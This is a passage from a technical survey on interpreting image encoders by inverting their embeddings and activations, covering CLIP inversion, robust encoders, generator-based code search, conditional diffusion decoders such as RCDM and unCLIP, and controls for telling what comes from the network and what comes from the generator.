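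A generative model also has to represent which images are likely, and here the evidence is against the claim. The same CLIP models gave high scores to the noise from the plain pixel search. The priors made the search end at natural images instead. Fort and Whitaker also adjusted the target by hand. They subtracted a multiple of the embedding of "Optical Character Recognition", because the prompt's words otherwise tended to appear in the picture, and a multiple of the embedding of "multiple exposure" to prevent overlapping scenes.

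*Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. CLIPSIM measures how well CLIP matches each image with its caption, and a lower FID is better.

| Method | FID | CLIPSIM | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search by Kazemi and colleagues | 140.1 | 61.4 | 4.8 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 22.7 | 5.7 |
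| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 36.9 | 8.4 |
| D’Orazio and colleagues | 72.5 | 38.6 | 9.5 |
| A trained diffusion model | 23.3 | – | 20.0 |

The pixel search matches the captions best by far but has the lowest Inception score. If CLIPSIM is the cosine multiplied by 100, the pixel search's match is about twice that of real photographs and captions. A high match therefore doesn't indicate a good image. Using three models also made a large difference on these captions, contrary to Fort and Whitaker's impression.

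D'Orazio and colleagues halved the FID of the single-model version by adding information from real photographs. Their search starts from a blurred photograph whose caption resembles the prompt, and it keeps the result close to the embeddings of similar photographs. To deal with the modality gap, they take the captions nearest to the prompt, find the rotation that best maps those captions' embeddings onto the embeddings of their images, and apply it to the prompt's embedding. Each step improves the images without providing evidence that CLIP has learned more than earlier results indicated.

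A better test of what CLIP contributes is to keep the search fixed and change the network. Kazemi and colleagues did this with three CLIP models of the same type, and the one trained on 400 million captioned images gave much better images than those trained on 12 and 15 million. So image quality depends on what the network has learned as well as on the priors. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models worked particularly badly for no obvious reason, which is hard to explain if image quality depends mostly on the priors.

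### Paintings by people and by AI

Inversion can also help investigate a pattern in a set of embeddings. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, computed CLIP embeddings for a mix of human and AI-generated paintings and found the directions along which the embeddings varied most. The two groups largely separated along the first two directions, although the calculation did not use the labels.

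The separation largely remained when the images were converted to greyscale and reduced to 112 by 112 pixels, so it did not seem to depend on colour or fine detail. A classifier using CLIP embeddings of random crops was 94% accurate when the crops were 40% as wide as the painting's shorter side, but only 52% accurate, close to guessing, when they were 10% as wide. The relevant patterns therefore seem to be larger than a brushstroke and smaller than the whole composition.

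Asperti then started from AI-generated paintings x₀ and changed them to move their embeddings along the first direction, v₁:

maximise (E(x₀ + δ) − μ) · v₁ − λTV(δ), with δ = ε tanh(u)

μ is the average embedding, and the search adjusts u, which keeps each pixel's change within ε. In four examples, pixel changes of less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 moved the paintings 0.21 to 0.40 along this direction, towards the human paintings, but the paintings looked almost the same to people. In a later comparison, the average shift over the whole collection was 0.079.

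Asperti takes this as evidence that CLIP relies on visual information that people hardly notice. But the inversion shows only that faint changes can move an embedding in this direction, and adversarial changes can probably move it in many others. The differences that separate real paintings survive shrinking and blurring, so they may have little in common with the changes the search found.

To identify those differences, Asperti tried to predict each painting's position from simpler measurements. The best predictors were scattering coefficients, which record the strength of edges and textures at several scales and how they occur together. They explained about 60% of the variation in position, and AI-generated paintings had higher values at every scale. When the search used these predictions in place of CLIP, its changes moved the paintings only about a quarter as far, so most of the pattern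 remains unexplained. Hidden watermarks from the image generators could also contribute to the differences.

### Ordinary and robust encoders

If an encoder is easy to move with faint changes, matching its embeddings tends to produce noise. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether adversarial training prevents this in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025). One of their training methods, FARE, starts with an ordinary CLIP encoder E₀ and trains a copy E to give the same embedding even after the worst small change δ to the image:

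min_w E_x[ max_δ ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖² ]

They then ran the same search on both encoders, starting from a noisy grey image and maximising the cosine similarity between its embedding and a photograph's, with no prior on the image. The ordinary encoder gave unreadable patterns. The robust one gave fairly accurate versions of the photograph, including its colours, structure and even small pieces of text. Different random starts produced mirrored or slightly shifted versions of the same scene.

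The embedding contains only 640 numbers, so even the robust encoder leaves well over 100,000 free directions, and the solution is not unique. Adversarial training changes which solutions the gradient leads to and makes it harder for a faint pattern to imitate an object.

The robust encoders were also better at predicting which of two images people judged more like a third. Accuracy was 87.2% for the ordinary encoder, 90.6% with FARE and 92.3% with a method that also uses class labels. As with robust classifiers, a clear image made using a robust encoder is evidence about that encoder and not the ordinary one, although FARE keeps the two encoders' embeddings of ordinary photographs close together.

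When the target was a sentence, the robust encoders produced recognisable but less realistic images, while the ordinary encoder produced mostly noise. Croce and colleagues suspect that the modality gap makes sentences harder to match.

The same comparison works for text. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained CLIP's text encoders to keep their embeddings stable when a character in the text changes. They then tried to recover 100 captions from their embeddings, starting from random text. They scored the results by word recall, which is the share of the original words that appear in any order, and by BLEU, which also takes order into account.

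| Text encoder | Cosine, ordinary | Cosine, robust | Word recall, ordinary | Word recall, robust | BLEU, ordinary | BLEU, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 34.4% | 46.4% | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 33.5% | 49.0% | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 43.7% | 54.8% | 5.6 | 12.2 |

The robust encoders did better on every measure but recovered only about half of the words and little of their order. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIP represents word order weakly, which would fit the example of the big kitten chasing the small dog. The ordinary ViT-g/14 encoder reached a cosine similarity of 0.94 but had the lowest BLEU score in the table, so a close match can come from the wrong input in text too.

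## Using a generator to match a whole embedding

Many images share nearly the same embedding, so a pixel search needs hand-written priors to find a natural image among them. A trained generator can replace these priors. *Code search* keeps an existing generator fixed and adjusts its latent code until the generated image has an embedding close to the target. A *conditional generator* is instead trained to produce an image directly from an embedding, without any search.

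### Searching the codes of a fixed generator

Code search looks for

z* = argmax_z cos(E(G(z)), h₀)

where z is the latent code, G the generator, E the encoder under study and h₀ the target embedding. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, used it to turn sentences into pictures, with CLIP as the encoder and a network named VQGAN as the generator. VQGAN's code is a grid of vectors, and VQGAN rounds each vector to the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook, before it draws the image. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the program passes the gradient across that step unchanged. The search runs as follows:

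1. Compute the CLIP embedding of the sentence. Encode an image of random pixels as the starting grid z, or a photograph if the aim is to edit it.
2. Round the vectors in z and generate the image.
3. Make many copies of the image, each with a random crop, flip, tilt, colour change and some noise.
4. Embed the copies and average their squared angular distance from the sentence's embedding.
5. Add a penalty proportional to the mean of z², backpropagate to z, and update it using Adam with a learning rate of 0.15.
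6. Repeat from step 2, for 400 steps in all.

Unrestricted searches tended to produce images that lacked structure. Using altered copies made the images more coherent but left patches of unwanted texture, which the penalty on z reduced. Crowson and colleagues also tested the alterations separately and found that random shifts, rotations and scalings led to less clutter and fewer duplicated objects, changes of perspective made the geometry more consistent, and noise helped to separate the foreground from the background. Stray textures and repeated objects are therefore signs that the search needs stronger constraints.

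In one test, researchers asked for paintings by six artists and ran the results through Google's reverse image search. Each time, the most similar image was a real painting by the named artist. VQGAN never receives the name, so the link between name and style must come from CLIP, even though VQGAN generates the image.

Code search needs no training, but it takes longer to produce each image. On a V100 graphics card, VQGAN-CLIP took 188 seconds per image. Two text-to-image models that need no search, minDALL-E and a public version of GLIDE, took 16 and 10 seconds. Training them took roughly 800 and 19,000 hours on the same kind of card, so they save computing time overall only after about 16,000 and 385,000 images. A researcher who wants to examine a few dozen embeddings is probably better off searching.

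### When the generator cannot make the image

A search can also fail because the generator is unable to produce any image with the target embedding. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and every image that the generator can make has an embedding in the direction (1, 0). For the target (1, 1), the best possible cosine is

(1 · 1 + 0 · 1) / (1 · √2) = 0.71

More steps can't improve this, but a generator able to match the target perfectly might also end at 0.71 if its search got stuck on a local peak.

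To tell these cases apart, one can first run the search on the embedding of an image generated from a random code z₁, starting from a different code. A cosine of 1 is possible for this target, because z₁ achieves it. If the search still stalls at 0.71, the search is at fault, and it may need a different learning rate, more steps or more starting points. If it gets close to 1 on several such targets but never exceeds 0.71 on the real one, the limit is more likely to be the range of images the generator can produce.

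This test isn't conclusive, since the generator's own images may be easier targets than an unusual photograph. The final cosine similarity should come from the unaltered image, because random crops and noise can lower it. The test is easier to run with image embeddings throughout because of CLIP's modality gap.

### Training a generator to take embeddings as input

A conditional generator needs no search at the time of use. The procedure is:

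1. Run a large set of photographs through the encoder and record the embedding of each.
2. Train the generator to recover each photograph from its embedding, while the encoder's weights stay fixed.
3. Give the trained generator the target embedding and let it draw an image.
4. Feed the image back into the encoder and measure the match.

The last step matters because step 3 doesn't prevent the generator from producing a realistic image with the wrong embedding.

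Dosovitskiy and Brox used this method to train the generators that DGN-AM later used. Each layer of the encoder needed its own generator, which took between 500,000 and 1,000,000 training steps with 64 images per step. They compared their results with those of Mahendran and Vedaldi's pixel search, again measuring errors relative to a different, randomly chosen photograph.

| Method | Sixth layer, pixels | Sixth layer, embedding | Logits, pixels | Logits, embedding |
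|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 80% | 19% | 84% | 9% |
| Trained generator | 55% | 48% | 63% | 29% |

The trained generator produces an image closer to the photograph than pixel search does, but the image's embedding is much further from the target. So a generated image can look like a better reconstruction and still be a worse example of the images to which the encoder gives nearly the same embedding as the photograph.

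Dosovitskiy and Brox also repeated the cycle up to 20 times, each time encoding the generated image and generating a new one from the result. The image changed little over several rounds, which suggests that the features the generator reproduces can also be recovered from its own images. A generator trained only on pixel error drifted quickly away from the photograph. Rapid drift is therefore a sign of a poor match, even if the first image looks plausible.

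Their generator produces only one image per embedding. They explain that adding random noise to its input would not have helped. The training set has only one photograph for each embedding, and training does not reward producing different images from the same embedding, so the generator could ignore the noise.

### RCDM: many images for one embedding

Diffusion models avoid this problem because they start from random noise and have to use it. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained a representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM) to remove noise from a photograph, given the photograph's embedding. A linear layer reduces the embedding from 2,048 numbers to 512, which adjust the activations throughout the denoising network. Different starting noise gives different images for the same embedding.

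Bordes and colleagues trained a separate RCDM for each embedding they examined. Most of the encoders were trained by *self-supervised learning*, which needs no class labels. A typical method crops a photograph or changes its colours, and trains the network to give the altered copies similar embeddings.

To check the match, Bordes and colleagues fed generated images back into the encoder and ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by how close their embeddings were to that of each generated image. A rank of 1 means that the photograph that supplied the target embedding came first. The average rank was 1.00 for the self-supervised encoders DINO and Barlow Twins, 1.01 for SwAV and 1.16 for SimCLR, but 5.65 for a network trained with labels. The researchers suggest that training with labels pulls photographs of the same class close together, so a small error can let several others rank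 above the original. A rank therefore depends on how crowded the embedding space is as well as on the quality of the match. In two examples where they also measured distances, the generated images were closer to the target than any photograph in the ImageNet training set.

When the samples match the embedding well, the embedding probably encodes the features they share and not the ones that vary. If ten images generated from one embedding all show a dog facing left, each on a different background, the embedding seems to contain the direction but not the background.

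### Backbone and projector embeddings

During training, a self-supervised network usually consists of a main network, the *backbone*, and a small network on top of it, the *projector*. Training compares the projector's output for the altered copies, but users later discard the projector because the backbone's embeddings work better for other tasks.

The samples from RCDM suggest a reason. Images generated from a backbone embedding were very similar to one another and kept even the pose and size of the animal, while those generated from a projector embedding varied much more. Bordes and colleagues separately trained linear classifiers on both kinds of embedding from four networks. Accuracy was 69% to 75% with the backbone embeddings and 61% to 65% with the projector embeddings, so the information the projector discards is useful for classification.

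They also altered a photograph and checked whether the samples changed with it. Backbone embeddings preserved the object's scale, the background colours, and whether the photograph was in colour or greyscale, although training had encouraged the network to ignore such changes. The embeddings did not preserve vertical shifts. Projector embeddings still seemed to preserve scale but had lost most of the colour information. The network trained with labels retained less information about the background and the object's style than the self-supervised backbones did.

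Samples can also help explain why a network performs badly. Bordes and colleagues trained a self-supervised network using only random crops, without colour changes. A classifier on its embeddings was 95% accurate on the training photographs but only about 20% accurate on new ones. Given the embedding of a guitar photograph, RCDM drew images with the same colours but without the guitar's shape. The network had apparently learned to recognise crops of the same photograph by their colours. Another network also learned colour and texture first. Given its embedding of a parrot after one pass through the training data, RCDM drew vehicles in the parrot's colours. Accurate shapes appeared only later in training.

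RCDM can also show how adversarial changes to an image affect its embedding. A faint adversarial change to a photograph of a dog moved the supervised network's embedding so far that RCDM generated a lion. With the self-supervised networks, RCDM still generated dogs until the change was large enough for people to see.

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) used reconstruction to compare a wider range of encoders. Encoders trained on image-based tasks retained much more image information than those trained only to match images with texts. *FeatInv*, a diffusion-based method from 2025, inverts activation maps that preserve each activation's location in the image, so it can also be applied to earlier layers.

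### When samples agree because of the generator

A detail can also stay constant because it is common in the generator's training data. Suppose 95% of the lawn mowers in the training photographs are on grass and the embedding contains nothing about the ground. The probability that all eight samples show grass is still 0.95⁸ = 66%. If half of the mowers were on grass, it would be 0.5⁸ = 0.4%. So when a detail usually goes with the object, its constancy is weak evidence that the embedding encodes it. The evidence is much stronger when the detail is unusual, for example if the original photograph shows a mower on sand and the samples do too.

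*Guidance*, a setting that exaggerates the influence of a diffusion model's input, can also make samples more alike. With GLIDE, stronger guidance made images for the same prompt converge on one camera angle and object size, though the prompt specified neither.

Conversely, a generator can vary or omit a detail that the embedding contains. An RCDM trained on ImageNet poorly reconstructed segmentation masks of street scenes, in which each kind of object has a flat colour. Bordes and colleagues then trained another RCDM on such masks without changing the encoder, and its reconstructions were almost exact. The embedding had contained the information, but the first generator had not learned to draw such images. This is the reach problem again, and the remedy is to train the generator on images like those under study.

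### What unCLIP shows about CLIP

In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) built unCLIP, a conditional generator for CLIP that OpenAI released as DALL·E 2. Its decoder is a diffusion model that turns a CLIP image embedding into a small image, which two further diffusion models enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The decoder can also take a caption, but for a probe it is better to leave this out, since the caption could supply details that the embedding lacks.

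Ramesh and colleagues made variations of an image by running the denoising process backwards to find the starting noise from which the decoder reproduces it. They then generated new images from that noise, adding fresh randomness along the way. Variations of a surrealist painting kept its clock and its style but changed less important details. When little randomness is added, the starting noise can preserve details that CLIP never encoded, so the more random variations are a better guide to what the embedding contains.

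Writing in a picture can make CLIP misclassify the object, which is a known weakness. When Ramesh and colleagues gave CLIP a photograph of a Granny Smith apple labelled "iPod", it assigned a probability of 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith". The decoder nevertheless drew apples from the embedding most of the time and never drew an iPod. The embedding therefore still contained information about the apple. A class score only measures how the embedding compares with the available labels, so a low score doesn't mean that the embedding has lost the object.

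They also reduced embeddings to the directions along which CLIP's embeddings vary most. With 20 directions, the decoder drew the general kind of scene, such as food and perhaps a container. With more, it drew tomatoes and a bottle. Keeping 319 of the 1,024 directions preserved nearly all the information.

Some reconstructions mixed up which object had which colour or size. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that CLIP's embeddings don't explicitly link properties to objects. GLIDE, a similar model that takes captions but not CLIP embeddings, did better when asked for a red cube on top of a blue one, which supports their explanation. They blame the decoder for the lack of detail in complex scenes such as Times Square, because it first generates the image at only 64 by 64 pixels.

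Sentences need an extra step because of the modality gap. Ramesh and colleagues use another network, the prior, to turn a caption into a plausible image embedding. In a small version of their system, feeding text embeddings directly into the decoder gave an FID of 16.55, and using the prior improved it to 7.99. But the prior can also add details that the sentence's own embedding does not contain.

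### Combining targets

Both procedures can use a target that no single photograph or sentence supplied. The simplest way to make one is to add up several targets with weights w_i, as Fort and Whitaker did when they subtracted 0.3 times the score for "multiple exposure". If û_i is the embedding of target i, scaled to length 1, then

Σ w_i cos(E(x), û_i) = ‖v‖ · cos(E(x), v), with v = Σ w_i û_i

so the search has a single combined target, v. Suppose the targets are (1, 0) and (0, 1) with equal weights. Then v = (1, 1), and an image that matches v perfectly has a cosine of only 0.71 with each part. A modest score on each part is therefore no sign of failure. VQGAN-CLIP does something similar by averaging the errors for several prompts. Combining "A watercolor painting" with "A baseball game" gave much the same picture as a single prompt that asked for a watercolour of a baseball game.

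Adding activations instead of cosines is riskier. When Nguyen and colleagues used DGN-AM to maximise the sum of two class logits, one unit often dominated. If "bell pepper" is easier to activate than "candle", the search can produce a pepper and no candle. They therefore added a term that penalises the difference:

maximise a₁ + a₂ − λ‖z‖ − γ|a₁ − a₂|

If one image gives two units activations of 20 and 2, and another gives 10 and 9, the sums are 22 and 19, so a search that maximises only the sum would favour the first. Adding the balancing term with γ = 1, and leaving out the penalty on z, changes the scores to 4 and 18. Each score is now twice the smaller activation, so raising the larger activation further does not improve the score. The method treats equal activations as equally strong responses. If the two units have very different normal ranges, it would make sense to divide each activation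 by a typical high value for that unit first.

The results varied with the pair of units. "Goldfish" and "brambling", a small bird, gave a red brambling, while "dining table" and "brambling" gave a bird sitting on a table. "American lobster" and "candles" produced people eating lobster, and "prison" and "candles" produced a prison at night. Such images can reveal something a unit responds to that a search on that unit alone would miss. They don't show that the network has a concept of the combination, since the search would look for a compromise between any two units.

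### Moving between embeddings and editing them

Another way to make a new target is to interpolate between two embeddings. The midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) along a straight line is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 0.71. A decoder trained on embeddings of length 1 may handle it badly. Ramesh and colleagues therefore rotated from one embedding to the other:

z(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) · z₁ + sin(tΩ) · z₂] / sin Ω

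z₁ and z₂ are the two embeddings, Ω is the angle between them, and t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5, the formula gives (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. They kept the decoder's noise fixed so that only the embedding changed. The images gradually blended the content and style of both originals. Bordes and colleagues interpolated along straight lines instead and also got readable images, even between a dog and a cup of espresso.

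A generator trained on photographs tends to draw something plausible even for in-between inputs, so smooth transitions don't prove that the encoder arranges images smoothly. Feeding the generated images back into the encoder would show whether their embeddings follow the intended path.

Text descriptions can also set the direction of the change. To turn a photograph of an adult lion into one of a cub, Ramesh and colleagues subtracted the text embedding of "a photo of an adult lion" from that of "a photo of lion cub", scaled the difference to length 1, and rotated the photograph's embedding towards the result. They usually rotated it between a quarter and a half of the way. Rotating it all the way would replace it with a difference between two text embeddings, which is unlikely to resemble the embedding of any image.

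Researchers can also edit an embedding's numbers directly. Bordes and colleagues took the embedding of a photograph of a dog wearing clothes and zeroed the elements that were most often active in its nearest neighbours. RCDM then generated clothes without a dog. When they instead replaced those elements with the values from a photograph of an unclothed dog, RCDM generated that dog wearing clothes. Allakhverdov and colleagues found that rotating an encoder's features predictably changed the colours of the reconstructed image.

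### Changing one sparse feature

The most selective edit changes a single SAE feature and regenerates the image, which requires a decoder that turns the encoder's activations into an image. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) describes several recent image generators that produce an encoder's features instead of pixels and therefore also need a decoder. Gu and colleagues used such a decoder to produce the reconstructions that helped a language model interpret features of bird photographs.

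The encoder divides a photograph into patches and computes an embedding h for each. Let a_k be the activation of feature k in a patch and w_k the direction that the autoencoder assigns to that feature. The edited embedding is

h′ = h + (c − 1) · a_k · w_k

With c = 1, nothing changes. If a_k is 2, then c = 3 adds 4w_k and c = 0 subtracts 2w_k, which removes the feature. Gu and colleagues add only this change to the original embedding instead of using the autoencoder's full reconstruction, whose errors would alter other parts of the image. They edit the smallest set of patches that contains at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches, then decode the result.

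For one feature, the most and least activating photographs suggested pale tail feathers, but the tail's position or the bird being in flight could also have explained the pattern. Raising the feature turned the tail white in the reconstructed image, which supported a more specific description. Adding such reconstructions improved the language model's predictions in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder, usually by one or two percentage points.

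The edits are imprecise. The activation of a single patch feature moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, so the visible change may not reflect the intended feature. Features of the summary vector that the encoder computes for the whole image moved as intended more often, 87.0% of the time. The decoder doesn't use that vector, so Gu and colleagues found the patch features that contributed most to the chosen summary feature and changed them together. Following the plain gradient instead made the image collapse at a much lower strength, perhaps because that gradient also contains adversarial patterns.

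### Reading activations out as text

The output of a probe can also be text. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the image that Stable Diffusion 3.5 is generating. A small network condenses the activations from one denoising step into 64 vectors and inserts them into the language model. After training on about 2.5 million questions and answers, the language model could often name details at step 6 of 28, when the partly denoised image was still too blurred to show them. It answered more accurately than a slightly larger model that was given the decoded image from the same step.

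A language model can guess plausible answers, just as an image generator can fill in plausible grass, so Yamamoto and colleagues tested it without activations and with activations from the wrong image. It did much worse both times. They also used its answers to identify the parts of Stable Diffusion that determine properties such as the colour of a door. Replacing the outputs of the top 4 of 1,375 parts with those from another image transferred the property 56% of the time, compared with 8% for randomly chosen parts. The answers are therefore connected to activations that affect the image. But a wrong answer can mean either that the activations lack the information or that the language model can't read it. The evaluation also relied on another language model to judge all the answers.

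### Comparing the four methods

The studies measure the match in different ways, so the ratings below are approximate. "Plain pixels" means a search without priors, and "constrained pixels" includes methods such as Direct Ascent Synthesis.

| | Plain pixels | Constrained pixels | Code search | Conditional generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Usually very close | Often close, but the constraints can lower it | Limited by the generator's reach and by the search | Often good, but not enforced when the image is drawn |
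| Realism | Mostly noise for ordinary encoders | Recognisable, with visible flaws | Usually coherent, with some stray textures | Highest, for images like the training data |
| Variety | Different noise from each start | Some variation between starts | Depends on the starting codes | High with diffusion, none with a generator that gives one image per embedding |
| Cost | A search for each image, no training | A search for each image, from seconds to minutes | Minutes per image in VQGAN-CLIP, no new training | Expensive training for each encoder, then no search |
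| Source of detail | The starting noise and the encoder's gradient | The encoder and the hand-written priors | The generator, steered by the encoder | The embedding, with gaps filled from the training photographs |

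## Telling the network's contribution from the generator's

A generator trained on photographs will usually produce a whole bird even if the probed unit responds only to the texture of feathers. In the training photographs, feathers nearly always come with a beak, wings and legs, and leaving these out would not raise the unit's activation.

The distribution behind EnergyDPS, the diffusion method of Zhou and colleagues, shows how strong this effect is. It gives each image x a probability proportional to p(x) exp(βs(x)), where p is the generator's own distribution and s is the activation. Split the image into the feather texture t and everything else, r. If the activation depends only on t, then

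q(t, r) ∝ p(t) · p(r | t) · exp(βs(t)), and so q(r | t) = p(r | t)

Features that the unit doesn't respond to appear in the synthesised images as often as they do in the generator's own images with the same texture. If 98% of the generator's images with feathers show a whole bird, 98% of the images for a feather detector will too, and a larger β doesn't help. Searching for one best latent code has a similar bias, because changing the code to strengthen the feathers usually adds more of the bird as well.

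Researchers can tell the network's contribution from the generator's by changing one of the network, the generator or the guidance, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing what happens to the image.

### Training the network on altered photographs

A sensible first check is whether the images can show what a network has learned even when it is unnatural. Nguyen and colleagues did this for DGN-AM, their 2016 method of searching a generator's codes. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For one network, they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order. For the second, they rotated the colour channels, which turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. For the third, they blurred the photographs with a radius of 3 pixels.

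The same generator was used throughout, and it was trained only on normal photographs. Images for ordinary classes often showed coherent, sharp objects in realistic colours, while those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, rotated colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. Each network had units for both kinds of class, so the difference must come from what the units had learned.

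If the images for altered classes had looked normal, the reason could have been either that the generator corrected the alteration or that the network never learned it. Testing whether the network can tell altered photographs from ordinary ones would distinguish between these explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the generator is not the only source of structure, colour and sharpness in their images, and the evidence supports little more than that. A network trained to tell a brambling from a cut-up brambling has to learn how the parts of the bird fit together. An ordinary CaffeNet has no cut-up classes, so it may be much less sensitive to the arrangement, and the generator could then be supplying it. The experiment shows that DGN-AM can display an arrangement that a unit has learned, but not that the arrangement always comes from the unit when a bird looks well arranged.

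Retraining a network takes a lot of computation, but one can make a similar comparison by keeping the network fixed and training a concept vector in different ways. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this with and without outlines of the objects, and found that the outlines changed the pictures, whereas the number of training images made little difference. They used no trained generator, but the same comparison would work with one.

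Another easy check is to compare units for similar classes. Nguyen and colleagues found that DGN-AM gave the bullfrog darker, rougher skin than the tree frog, and the impala longer horns than the hartebeest. The training photographs that most strongly activated these units differed in the same ways. Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable in both the synthesised images and the photographs. In preliminary results, maximising the class probability instead of the logit produced distinct patterns for the two elephants. The generator could therefore draw some difference between them, but maximising the logit had not revealed it.

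### Whole buses and parts of buses

DGN-AM produced a single, centred lamp for "table lamp", but for many dog breeds it produced patches of fur instead of a dog on four legs. Either the method had failed for these classes, or the units had learned something other than the standard view of the object.

Nguyen and colleagues took five classes whose generated images lacked a standard, or canonical, view. They moved the canonical photographs of each class into a new class, used altered copies to bring every class up to about 1,300 images, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. Maximising the units for the new classes produced canonical images, including a whole school bus with wheels and windows, and an Irish terrier standing on its feet. Maximising the units for the original classes, which kept the remaining photographs, produced images like the earlier ones.

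The generator could evidently draw a whole bus all along, but it did so only when the unit had learned from whole buses. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the share of canonical photographs in the original classes:

| Images usually not canonical | Canonical photographs | Images often canonical | Canonical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
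| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

They infer that an image lacks a canonical view when the unit's training photographs are too varied. The table mostly fits this explanation, but cups and joysticks have nearly the same share and had opposite results. The new classes were also unusual. If the original school bus class had 1,300 photographs, 2% is only 26, so each would have appeared about 50 times in slightly different versions. The unit may have learned those particular buses, which would make a whole bus easier to produce than in an ordinary class.

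### Removing the class from the generator's photographs

Even if the network has learned what a lawn mower looks like, the generator has usually been trained on images of lawn mowers too. To check whether DGN-AM was copying photographs, Nguyen and colleagues compared each synthesised image with the closest training photograph of the same class, measured by pixels and by the embeddings at each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no evidence of copying. But a generator can learn how mowers usually look without memorising any one photograph.

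A stricter control is to train the generator without the target class. *An Adversarial Framework for Generating Unseen Images by Activation Maximization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) explains why this doesn't work with the usual search. The search tends to return whichever class from the generator's training data activates the target unit most, so a search for a lawn mower might return a tractor.

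Their method, ProbeGAN, therefore makes activation maximisation part of the generator's training. ProbeGAN combines a generator with two discriminators, which try to tell its images from photographs:

- a generator that takes a class as input, including the class missing from the photographs
- a discriminator for the classes that do appear in the photographs
- a discriminator that covers all classes but receives no class label

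The discriminator without labels can push the generator towards natural images of the missing class, even though there are no photographs of that class to compare them with. Information about what distinguishes the class has to come from the classifier. ProbeGAN produced much higher-quality images of unseen classes than the methods it was compared with, but quality alone doesn't show that the images accurately reflect what the classifier has learned. Because the generator learns to raise the activation, it could also learn adversarial patterns, and only the discriminators discourage this.

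If a mower's handle and blades appear after mowers are removed from the generator's training data, they probably come from the classifier, though the generator may have learned handles from wheelbarrows. If the handle doesn't appear, the classifier may not use it, or the new generator may be unable to draw it. Near-duplicate classes, such as ImageNet's "sunglass" and "sunglasses", should be removed together.

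To find out about the grass, it is better to keep the mowers and change how often they appear on grass. The generator then remains able to draw both. Under the EnergyDPS formula, if grass changes the activation by Δ in otherwise identical images, the odds of grass in the results are

odds in the generator's mower images × exp(βΔ)

With β = 2, this gives:

| Effect of grass on the activation | Generator with 95% of mowers on grass | Generator with 50% of mowers on grass |
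|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 0.5 | 98% | 73% |
| None | 95% | 50% |
| Lowers it by 0.5 | 87% | 27% |

The first generator produces mostly images with grass, even if grass lowers the activation, while the balanced one makes the three cases easy to tell apart. Real searches only approximate this formula, but the same reason for balancing the photographs applies.

### Probing an untrained network

An untrained copy of the probed network has the same layers and filter sizes but random weights. If the same procedure produces equally clear objects for the copy's units, their clarity can't be evidence of what training taught the network.

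Bordes and colleagues made this comparison with RCDM, their diffusion model that generates images from an embedding. They used three versions of ResNet-50: one with random weights, one trained with class labels and one trained by the self-supervised method DINO. They gave each network a photograph of a dog and a satellite image of the Earth, then generated several samples from each embedding with an RCDM trained for that network. As in their other tests, the network trained with labels ignored the background. They compared the untrained network only by eye, because the ranks they used to measure the match cover only trained networks.

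An untrained network's embedding can still be informative. Suppose a layer with arbitrary weights computes x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂ from two pixels. If the results are 1.8 and 1.2, the pixels must be 0.2 and 0.8. A conditional generator trained on such embeddings can learn to recover the pixels, so its samples may resemble the original photograph even though the network has learned nothing. If a detail stays constant across the samples for both the trained and the untrained network, both embeddings may contain it, but training need not be the reason. If it stays constant only for the trained network, training is probably the reason.

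Networks early in training also help, because they show which details appear first. Bordes and colleagues took a network trained for one pass through the data, generated images from its embedding of a parrot photograph, and got vehicles. The colours came from the embedding, but the generator must have supplied much of what made the images look like vehicles. Someone who saw only those samples and not the original photograph could easily have mistaken the network for a vehicle detector.

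The simplest version for activation maximisation is to pick random units in the untrained copy and run the same search with the same generator. Their activations may have a very different range from those in the trained network, so the learning rate may need adjusting before the images are comparable.

### Changing the generator

A detail that comes from the unit should still appear with a different generator. Wang and Ponce ran two searches at one site in monkey visual cortex, each with a different generator. A curved edge appeared in both searches and a bird in only one, so the edge is the better candidate for what the site responds to.

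The two generators should be trained on different photographs. DGN-AM's generator, the ImageNet version of RCDM and the diffusion model in EnergyDPS all learned from ImageNet, so they could all put a lawn mower on grass because of the photographs they share. Three pictures with grass would then be much weaker evidence about the network than they seem.

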